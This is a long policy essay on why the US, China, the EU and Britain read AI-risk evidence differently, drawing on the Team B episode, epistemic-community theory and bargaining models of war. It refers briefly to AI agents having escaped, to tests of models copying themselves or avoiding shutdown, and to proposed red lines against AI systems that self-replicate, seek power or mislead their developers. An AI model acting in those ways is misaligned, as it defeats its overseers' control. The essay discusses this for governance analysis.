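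The European Union has gone furthest in turning the worry into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The definition includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security", and the law presumes that a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks, including loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" differently, to mean the effects of widespread use, such as job losses, and they class loss of control as a malfunction.

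The European law is older than the first edition of the safety report, so the report can't have caused it. Bengio also led one of the groups that drafted the code, so the code isn't independent evidence that European officials reached the same conclusions. European leaders were worried about falling behind too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan at the Paris summit to mobilize €200 billion for AI, and that same week the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI.

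The British government founded the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025, days after the refusal in Paris, it became the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The change was smaller than the name suggests, because the institute still runs the secretariat of the international report and still studies loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use its tests of whether models could copy themselves.

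### A dialogue with two names

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. Before they met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure "the development of AI is always under human control".

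Trump and Xi agreed on regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, calls them "a dialogue on artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

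Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for AI in general. The difference could matter if the two governments have to decide what counts as an incident. No incident so far would qualify under the narrow meaning, but a chatbot's mistake might under the broad one. The White House clearly intends the broad meaning, so a careful definition could solve the problem.

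The US and China still have to define which AI incidents they would report to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

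Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, once saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and once that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let AI make many smaller decisions on its own. Neither government has explained how the agreement would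 work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent saw no contradiction between this and an agreement about human control. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new restrictions that same week, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times.

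None of this required the two governments to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The Biden administration had also held a round of talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. So two presidents with very different views of AI risk reached rather similar understandings with Xi.

### Is it culture?

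The main problem for explanations based on strategic culture is that policies changed faster than inherited assumptions about threats should. The US government revoked its requirement for safety reports less than fifteen months after introducing it. About fifteen months after hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the British government dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name.

The United States has also taken unlikely dangers seriously before, so a national habit of ignoring them is unlikely to explain how it reads the evidence on AI. Sanger and Volz recall Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine". After the attacks of September 2001, Cheney feared that Pakistani scientists might help Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, and he held that the government had to act even if the chance was remote. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is more than ten times Cheney's 1 percent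 threshold.

A proponent of strategic culture could reply that Americans react strongly to human enemies and weakly to accidents. There is some support for this. At a cybersecurity conference in September 2026, Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, described handling AI responsibly as keeping it away from "people who would do us harm". He didn't directly address the recent incidents in which agents had escaped. But Biden's order had covered AI evading human control, which can happen without a human enemy. If culture can explain both the order and its repeal, it is the kind of theory Johnston warned against.

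A country's position in the AI race explains more of the difference between governments at any one time. Suppose slowing down for a year would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 1% to 0.5%, but raise the chance of losing the race from 30% to 40%. A government should accept that trade only if it thinks losing control would be more than 20 times as bad as losing the race. A government with no prospect of winning gives up much less by slowing down. This fits the EU, which has few leading AI companies to hold back. It also fits China's calls for coordination, since a country that is behind may gain from anything that restrains the leader. But China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel reported by VOA.

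This explanation can't account for the American reversal, though, because the United States was already ahead in 2023. It also doesn't easily explain Trump's answer about extinction. A president who had done the sum above would be concerned about both dangers, but more concerned about one. Trump said he had no concern at all about extinction, although a politician's reply to a reporter may not fully reflect what he believes.

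Industry pressure has some effect. Michael Garcia, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they hear about a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. But companies don't all want the same thing, and they don't always win. The heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, and Trump rejected the idea. The chip restrictions in November went against Nvidia's interests. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of its AI law for two years, but the rules for general-purpose models took effect the next month.

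In the United States, the change of government is the explanation that best fits the timing. The repeal of Biden's order and the refusal to back the second edition both followed the 2024 election more closely than they followed any finding about AI. Sanger and Volz also report that some Trump administration officials want to do more about safety but are afraid of getting ahead of the president. The official position may therefore reflect the president's own reading of the evidence, or his lack of interest in it.

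Britain is a less straightforward case. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, so the change of government should have made policy stricter. Instead, ministers delayed the bill, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that they did so partly to stay in line with the new administration in Washington. If so, the change of government in the United States affected British policy. China offers no test of how a change of leader affects policy, because Xi has led it since 2012 and nobody can separate his outlook from the country's.

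Jasanoff's idea holds up better than strategic culture because it concerns how governments handle evidence and makes no prediction about how worried they will be. British policy changed direction, but ministers still rely on a trusted expert institute. The EU wrote its code of practice with around a thousand participants, which resembles the search for agreement that Jasanoff found in Germany. Americans kept arguing about the motives of one another's experts. But these categories are broad, and examples that fit them are easy to find once you know what to look for. The American refusal to back the 2026 edition doesn't seem to have followed any public challenge to its findings.

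### Team B

People within a single government can also read the same intelligence in opposite ways. In 1976 a board of outside advisers to the US president complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment in which outsiders would see the same secret files as the government's analysts and write their own assessments. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the best-known group, which dealt with Soviet aims.

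The government's analysts, Team A, thought that Soviet leaders wanted to be as strong as possible but probably doubted that they could gain a decisive advantage. Pipes's Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and accused the analysts of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Snyder made a similar complaint the following year, so the two teams disagreed partly over a theory of Soviet strategic culture.

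Team B's treatment of missing evidence was its weakest point. The analysts had found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without sound. Team B found the absence of such a system hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. But finding the system would have raised Team B's estimate of the threat, so under Bayes' rule, not finding it should have lowered that estimate at least slightly. Some of Team B's forecasts were also far too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. It is harder to determine what Soviet leaders privately believed about winning a nuclear war.

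The organizers had chosen people for Team B known to take a darker view than the CIA, so the exercise can't show how often Americans would otherwise have split this way. It does show that nationality and access to evidence don't determine how people read it. Pipes and Paul Nitze, another member of Team B, both joined Ronald Reagan's administration in 1981. Reagan's election gave the White House influential supporters of views that most CIA analysts had rejected five years earlier.

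## Can a community of experts create agreement between states?

Pipes and Nitze gained influence in 1981 because the new president already shared their view of the Soviet Union. Experts may also be able to change what a government wants. If experts in rival countries gave their governments the same advice, those governments might come to agree even if their leaders strongly disagreed at first.

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, calls a group that can do this an epistemic community. It is a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different professions and countries, but they share four things:

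1. values that give them a reason to act
2. beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
3. tests of validity, meaning standards for judging whether a claim in their field is sound
4. a policy project, which they expect to make people better off

Interest groups, like epistemic communities, can have common values and a common project. Haas distinguishes the two by how they would respond if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. An epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the disputes over whaling, Haas counts the scientists who studied whales as an epistemic community, but not the industry's managers or the environmental campaigners.

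### From uncertainty to institutions

The process begins when governments face a problem they don't understand, often after a crisis. They turn to experts, who explain the problem's causes and the probable effects of each policy. This can change what a government thinks is in its interest. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international organizations, where their account becomes the normal way to think about the problem. If this happens in several countries, their policies may converge and stay aligned long after the crisis.

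Protection of the ozone layer is one of Haas's main examples. Atmospheric scientists warned that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of these chemicals. Some of the scientists worked for a company that made them, and stood by their conclusions even though this hurt their employer.

Haas thinks governments in this position need to know how a process works and what would follow from a particular action more than they need estimates of an event's probability. So skeptics and concerned researchers could advise governments together without settling whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% or 25%, as long as they agreed on how a catastrophe could come about and what would make it less likely. But Haas's theory is about which experts have influence, not whether they are right, and a community can persuade every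 government of something false.

### The arms control experts

The closest precedent for AI is the group of American physicists, economists and strategists who worked out the theory of nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that this group gave both superpowers a shared understanding of arms control. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so these experts relied on models and abstract theories, as many AI risk researchers do.

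Their central idea was that both countries were safer if neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. This made missile defense look dangerous. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles, and one country builds a defense that can stop 200. The defense would do little against a full attack. But if the country that built it struck first and destroyed all but 150 of the other side's missiles, the defense could stop the entire response. The other country would want more missiles, and in a crisis it would have a reason to fire before it lost them. According to a historian quoted in Adler's notes, most American military leaders found such theories odd, since they seemed to imply that the United States should leave its own cities undefended.

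The experts spread their ideas in several ways. The journal *Daedalus* published an issue on arms control in 1960, and an expanded edition sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer and a leading advocate of arms control, became President Kennedy's science adviser. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and in a smaller study group that ran for ten years from 1965. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in India, two Americans presented a paper on how missile defense could affect the arms race.

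Soviet leaders were slow to accept the argument. When the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, explained it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied that defense was moral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites. Adler sees the treaty as the American experts' ideas put into practice.

### Did knowledge or interest produce the treaty?

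The obvious objection is that Soviet leaders signed because the treaty suited them. Adler notes in a footnote that they thought the United States was well ahead in technology, wanted formal equality with it and better relations with the West, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. A country that is losing a race in missile defense has reason to stop it whether or not it accepts a theory of stability.

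*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the treaty's supporters never agreed on what it was for. Some wanted disarmament, some a stable balance, and others an advantage over the Soviet Union, and the treaty offered each group something. Nitze had campaigned for American missile defense in 1969, yet he helped negotiate the treaty.

The case for the experts' influence is stronger on the American side. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why the country with the better technology would give up most of its defenses. But by then many senators doubted that the defenses were worth building, and the program had survived a 1969 Senate vote by the narrowest possible margin. Scientists had testified against it at length. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported the program, complained that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defense opposed it. On the Soviet side,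 it is hard to show that the meetings with American scientists did more than give officials a respectable argument for something they had other reasons to want.

The arms control experts Adler describes were at first all American and divided into factions. Their rivals included people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and people who thought a nuclear war could be won. The experts' ideas had a chance of becoming a treaty only after the US government chose them as its basis for negotiating. Adler's case differs from the usual picture, in which scientists around the world reach a consensus and then persuade their governments.

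### When experts don't get their way

Haas recognized from the beginning that experts' influence has limits. When experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue. Leaders may also ask for advice only to justify what they already want to do, to have someone to blame if it goes wrong, or to defend a policy of waiting. Experts have the most influence when an issue is new and leaders have no firm views on it. Climate scientists had a harder task than ozone scientists partly because economies already depended on fossil fuels when the climate warnings reached governments.

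In a 2004 article, Haas argued that scientists have more influence when they reach their conclusions independently of policymakers. That is difficult for AI because many of the people who know the most about the leading systems work for the companies that governments would have to regulate.

Agreement among experts doesn't always favor cooperation. Haas notes that in negotiations over international commodity trade, the experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed. If American and Chinese experts agreed that nobody could verify a limit on training AI models, their governments might reasonably give up on setting one.

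Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on the theory has looked at groups of scientists and at single cases. This is a serious weakness if researchers tend to pick cases that ended in a treaty, because the research then leaves out cases where experts agreed but governments ignored them. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia, describes some less successful programs from the 1990s. A network of scientists and strategists had supported these programs, but many eventually faltered, and people have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. The ABM Treaty also ended, when the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

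### Do AI risk researchers meet the four conditions?

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk share some important values with skeptics such as LeCun, including the wish to prevent human extinction. But researchers who study the present harms of AI often put those harms first. These groups can agree that extinction would be terrible and still want a government to spend its limited time on different problems.

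Causal beliefs are the bigger obstacle. Haas suggests identifying a community's members by checking whether their models share the same key variables. For the concerned researchers, the main variables are how capable an AI system is and what goals it has. For Narayanan and Kapoor, they are how fast people adopt it and how well institutions limit its use. For Gebru and others who focus on present harms, much depends on who controls a system and whom they use it on. By this test they form three rival communities, and a minister who asked all three what to regulate would get three different answers. Each community could also find some support in the international report by Bengio and colleagues, who don't choose between them.

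The camps also don't share a standard for valid evidence. Many concerned researchers give weight to theoretical arguments backed by laboratory demonstrations. Narayanan and Kapoor think laboratory results reveal little until people deploy a system, and researchers of present harms look for documented injuries to real people. The arms control experts couldn't observe a nuclear war, but they could estimate how many bombers or missiles would survive a surprise attack, and people with different politics could check the calculation. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for loss of control. Tests of whether a model can copy itself or avoid shutdown may eventually provide a similar shared check, if skeptics accept that the results matter.

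Concerned researchers agree that governments should do more about safety, but they disagree about how much more. Soares wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Nanda works on safety inside a company that is trying to build very advanced AI. Opposing camps sometimes agree on policy more than one would expect from their theories, as Narayanan and Kapoor's side and the *AI 2027* side did in a joint statement.

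There is some evidence that concerned researchers aren't just an interest group. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants expected to become far less worried if someone found a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment. Haas would expect roughly this of an epistemic community, but it is easier to predict that you will change your mind than to do it, especially if your career depends on the problem.

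### Scientists from China and the West

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the most serious attempt to build such a community across the two leading AI powers. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with Pugwash, which it credits with influencing the ABM Treaty and several other agreements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Each produced a public statement.

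The signatories include leading computer scientists in both China and the West. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the first three statements, and Hinton signed the second and third, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. So experts living under rival governments can read the evidence in much the same way.

The Beijing statement was the most specific. It proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about its ability to do any of these things. In Venice, the signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to prepare together for emergencies. In Shanghai, the signatories focused on the danger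 that AI systems will not follow human intentions.

The red lines don't give a probability of catastrophe, which fits Haas's view of what governments need. But they imply a shared causal account, in which a system that can copy itself and deceive its developers could escape human control. The signatories still need an agreed way to tell when a system has crossed a line. For example, the line on cyberattacks covers only attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Two people who support that line could easily disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face counts.

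LeCun, Narayanan and Gebru, the best-known representatives of the rival camps, didn't sign. The dialogues bring together scientists who want to reduce extreme risks, so their agreement shows that concerned researchers in China and the West can agree with each other, but not that concerned researchers and skeptics are converging. This agreement across countries is a smaller achievement, but it is still useful to governments that suspect warnings about AI are a rival's trick.

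It is much less clear that governments have adopted these experts' priorities. The United Nations held six months of consultations before a 2026 meeting on AI and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. People who write to such a consultation aren't a representative sample of the public or of experts. Still, a country with little AI of its own can understand the dangers well and worry more about falling behind, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the governments' answer.

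### Has the theory failed, or is it too early to say?

The conditions that Haas's theory requires seem to be missing at the moment. The rival camps don't share causal beliefs or tests of validity. The IDAIS signatories come much closer to sharing them, but they don't have the kind of access that the arms control experts had under Kennedy. Leaders must also feel uncertain enough to want help. Trump's statement that he had no concern about extinction suggests that he doesn't feel that way, and the US and Chinese governments already have strong views about the race between them.

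But if every failure is taken to mean that the conditions weren't met, no evidence could show the theory is wrong. Johnston made the same complaint about many accounts of strategic culture. For a fair test, we have to specify in advance what would count as meeting the conditions.

Suppose experts whom the American and Chinese governments both trust, including some skeptics, agree on a test for loss of control and on what result would be dangerous. A leading model then fails the test, and the experts all accept the result. If both governments adopt a demanding limit that they had previously rejected, with no change of leader and no change in who is ahead, that would be good evidence for Haas's theory. If each government still does whatever suits its position in the race, the theory has failed for AI. If the experts can't agree on the test, the theory remains untested. The limit has to be demanding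 because two governments may accept an easy one for reasons unrelated to expert advice.

The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could provide an earlier, weaker sign of the experts' influence. Any government would want to hear about an AI system that shuts down a hospital. But unless a government had accepted the experts' account of how people could lose control of AI, it would have much less reason to ask about a model that copied itself without permission and did no damage. If the two governments include such cases in their definition of an incident, the scientists have probably had some influence. Kyle Chan predicts that the governments will focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would leave those cases out.

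## What can sharing evidence do for cooperation?

If the Chinese government reported that a Chinese model had copied itself without permission, American officials might learn something they had no other way to discover. They might also think it mattered much less than Chinese officials did. Disclosure can tell one side what only the other knew, but it can't settle a disagreement about how to interpret a fact they both know. Political scientists have studied both problems as causes of war, because states that go to war have also missed a deal that would have left both better off.

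### What each side knows and hides

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states want to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the shares a and b of what is at stake. Both should prefer peace if A's share x satisfies:

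p − a < x < p + b

The range of possible deals can vanish if the states disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each will demand at least $80 of the $100. Before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. He had much better intelligence about Russia's forces than the Russians had about Japan's, and Japan won.

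Fearon asks why states in this position don't simply tell each other what they know. His answer is that they also want a good deal, which gives them a reason to mislead. If threatening to fight always won concessions, a state would make the threat whether or not it meant it, so other states would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

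The same incentives apply to AI. A government that seems unworried about catastrophe appears to need an agreement less, so it can ask for more in return for signing, while one that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate its worry. Either may also hide how capable its best models are. Fearon's remedy is a signal that a bluffing state wouldn't want to send, such as mobilizing troops. A government could similarly signal concern by delaying its own most advanced model, if the other side could verify the delay.

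### When both sides know the same facts

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) model war between two rational states that can start with different priors about who would win. The war is a random walk in which each battle moves one side closer to victory, and the states can bargain as they fight. In this model, the next dispute is less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. A natural explanation is that fighting gives the states information they couldn't get by talking.

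For AI, this suggests that people with different priors will need to see what happens, not just share information. But accidents and test results are harder to interpret than battles, because both armies know that winning a battle brings victory closer, while skeptics and concerned people disagree about whether a failed safety test brings catastrophe closer at all.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that Smith and Stam explain too little. If differences in priors come from education, culture or experience, they are really differences in information, and if they don't, it isn't clear what they are. Saying that nations fight because their priors differ would then be like saying that they fight because they like fighting.

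Fey and Ramsay also show that the beliefs of states with a common prior can diverge after they learn the same fact. In a version of their example about AI, two governments have each narrowed the future down to three equally likely scenarios, one of them dangerous. Both include the same dangerous scenario and the same safe one, but each has a different third scenario, which is also safe. A public report then rules out the second government's third scenario, which raises its estimate of the danger from one third to one half. The first government had already ruled that scenario out, so its estimate stays at one third. If they told each other everything they had ruled out, both would end up at one half.

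Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, replied that different priors are still a useful way to study how rational rivals settle disagreements. Who is right may not matter much for sharing evidence. A researcher's twenty years of watching technologies succeed and fail may count as information in Fey and Ramsay's sense, but nobody can put it in an incident report. A government deciding whether to disclose more could ask whether seeing the complete file would change its rival's view, since sending it would achieve little otherwise.

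### How much agreement does a decision need?

Two governments can adopt the same precaution without agreeing on the risk. In a simple model, a government should act when:

risk × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000, and a precaution would cause a loss of 50 in the same units but remove 10% of the risk. The government should take the precaution if it puts the risk above 50 / (10% × 100,000), or 0.5%. The table applies this threshold to the skeptic and the concerned person from the earlier odds calculation, who both saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten.

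| | Estimate of the risk | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic, before | 0.1% | 10 | No |
| Skeptic, after | 1% | 100 | Yes |
| Concerned person, before | 25% | 2,500 | Yes |
| Concerned person, after | 77% | 7,700 | Yes |

The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76, but they now agree about the precaution. An observer who measured only the gap would conclude that sharing the evidence had failed.

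The same evidence can also create a new disagreement. Before seeing it, neither person would have supported a precaution that cost 5,000 and removed 10% of the risk. Afterwards, only the concerned person supports it. So shared evidence may win broad support for audits while worsening the dispute over a long pause.

Some skeptics in the 2023 collaboration seem to have had a low threshold for action. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another who called the overall risk "far too high considering the stakes". The model only partly supports the skeptic who wanted the same policy whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. With the numbers above, both estimates lead to the same decision about a precaution that costs 50, but to different decisions about one that costs 1,000. The skeptics' median estimate for existential catastrophe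 was only 0.12%, so someone who would act at 1% might not act yet.

The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If it removed only 1% of the risk, a government would need to estimate the risk at above 5% before paying for it. Evidence about whether a precaution works can therefore matter as much as evidence about the danger, and researchers can often get the former sooner.

The model leaves out the temptation to let others pay. Suppose ten states would each suffer a tenth of the loss, all put the risk at 1%, and can each pay 50 to remove 10% of whatever risk remains. If all ten pay, the risk falls by 65%, which is worth 65 to each state, more than the 50 it paid. But if nine pay, the tenth gets a benefit of 61 for free, and paying 50 would bring it only about 4 more. Every state has this reason to hold back, even though they all agree about the evidence. If they all put the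 risk at 25%, paying 50 would bring the tenth state about 97, so it would no longer gain by holding back. Evidence can therefore reduce free-riding, but only if it raises estimates far enough above the level at which joint action becomes worthwhile.

### Four ways to share evidence

| Form | Obstacle it reduces | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging incident reports | Private information about accidents | Different readings, and doubts about what the sender left out |
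| Joint evaluation | Private information about a model | Different readings of the result |
| Agreeing beforehand what a result would mean | Different readings | Private information |
| Giving the other side access | Private information, including doubts about the source | Different readings, though each side can choose tests it finds convincing |

Incident reports could be most useful in the first hours of a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China. It isn't clear how the government responsible would convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. Calling it an accident wouldn't be enough, since an attacker would say the same. A report that arrived before the victim had noticed anything would be more convincing, because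 a real attacker who sent one would expose its own operation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models through the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on. But public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that expects sanctions or public criticism in response to a warning has good reason not to send one.

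Joint evaluation gives both sides a result that neither has to take on trust. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models enemies who learn about each other from offers, which they can manipulate, and from battles, which they can't. A joint test is a little like a battle in this respect, although a government could still bring a weaker model than its best one or insist on tests it expects to pass. In Slantchev's model, states learn more from offers than from battles. Negotiators might likewise learn a good deal about a rival's worries by seeing which limits on AI it accepts and which it refuses.

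If both sides record before a test what each result would mean to them, neither can later claim to have expected an embarrassing result all along. They could also agree on what to do about each result, and their different beliefs can make a deal easier. Suppose a skeptical government sees only a 1% chance that a model will fail a test. It could promise to accept a pause costing 5,000 if the model fails, and would expect that promise to cost about 50 on average. A concerned government, which thinks failure is much more likely, should value the promise more and might offer something in return.

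Such a promise would be hard to enforce. If the model failed and the skeptical government then put the risk at 1%, a pause that removed 10% of the risk would be worth only 100 to it, and it would want to back out. Private information could also prevent the deal, because each government should be wary if the other might already have run the test in secret.

Access to models lets each side look for the evidence that would change its own mind, which is valuable because the two groups in 2023 mostly found different questions informative. It would help Chinese evaluators most, since the best American models are closed to them. They could test those models under supervision on the developer's own computers, without receiving the weights, but they would still have to trust that they were testing the real model.

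### What disclosure can cost

A useful incident report may contain what a rival wants to know. A full account of how an AI broke into a power company shows how good the model is at hacking, and perhaps how to repeat the attack. Governments have long faced this problem with military secrets. Fearon notes that states rarely publicize their war plans because an enemy who knew them would fight better.

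Disclosure can also speed up a race, because evidence that AI is dangerous is often evidence that it is powerful. In the example above, an alarming report raised the skeptic's expected benefit from a precaution from 10 to 100. But if the same report showed that advanced AI was a bigger prize than the skeptic had thought, the skeptic would also expect to lose more by falling behind. If the expected loss from taking the precaution rose from 50 to 200, the skeptic would still reject it, and would be keener to build AI despite being more worried about it.

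Finally, a rival can use shared evidence against whoever shared it. An American company might publish an accident report to show that its testing works, and officials in Beijing might cite it as proof that American companies are reckless. Evidence seldom shifts ordinary readers' views in the opposite direction, but a government can promote a hostile interpretation that its own experts don't believe. Keeping reports confidential would limit all three problems, but it would also stop independent researchers from checking the reports, making them less convincing to anyone who already distrusts both governments.

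### Is the real problem a conflict of interests?

The best argument for sharing evidence is that it can prevent disasters nobody wants, even when the parties disagree about extinction risk. An essay from IGCC (2025), a research institute on global conflict at the University of California, argues that conflicting interests are necessary but not sufficient for war. It also argues that a stronger state should get better terms, but that its strength doesn't explain why the two sides fight instead of settling. By the same reasoning, rivalry between the United States and China doesn't by itself explain why they would fail to adopt a precaution that benefits both. Missing information might explain that failure, and exchanging reports is a small burden compared with a crisis over an accident that looked like an attack.

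The two governments also share some worries, including AI attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of AI to make biological weapons. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called AI almost entirely positive but said some negative aspects required great care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Evidence about hacking might influence a government with that view, even if talk of extinction doesn't.

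Someone who thinks interests matter more can accept all of this and point to the same summit. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks, while Trump said that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation. The summit produced no major breakthrough on AI or on the new American chip restrictions. China could still bargain with minerals because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, as The Straits Times reported. Better test results wouldn't have settled either dispute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to allow talks on AI, but considers a grand bargain "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

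The deeper argument for this view comes from Fearon's other main explanation for war, the commitment problem. Two states may know everything about each other and still fail to agree, because one of them would later gain by breaking the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence and gives it more weight than private information. A state that built superintelligence first might become so strong that nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. A rival that foresees this may prefer to attack while it still can. Sharing evidence that superintelligence was close could make such an attack more likely.

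The argument that cooperation depends on interests seems stronger for expensive limits on AI. A pause would cost far more than an incident report, and each government would worry more about the other cheating. But a bargain over interests would also require evidence, because each government would have to know whether the other was secretly training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need access to data centers that both countries guard closely, so governments may find this evidence harder to share than evidence about the dangers of AI.
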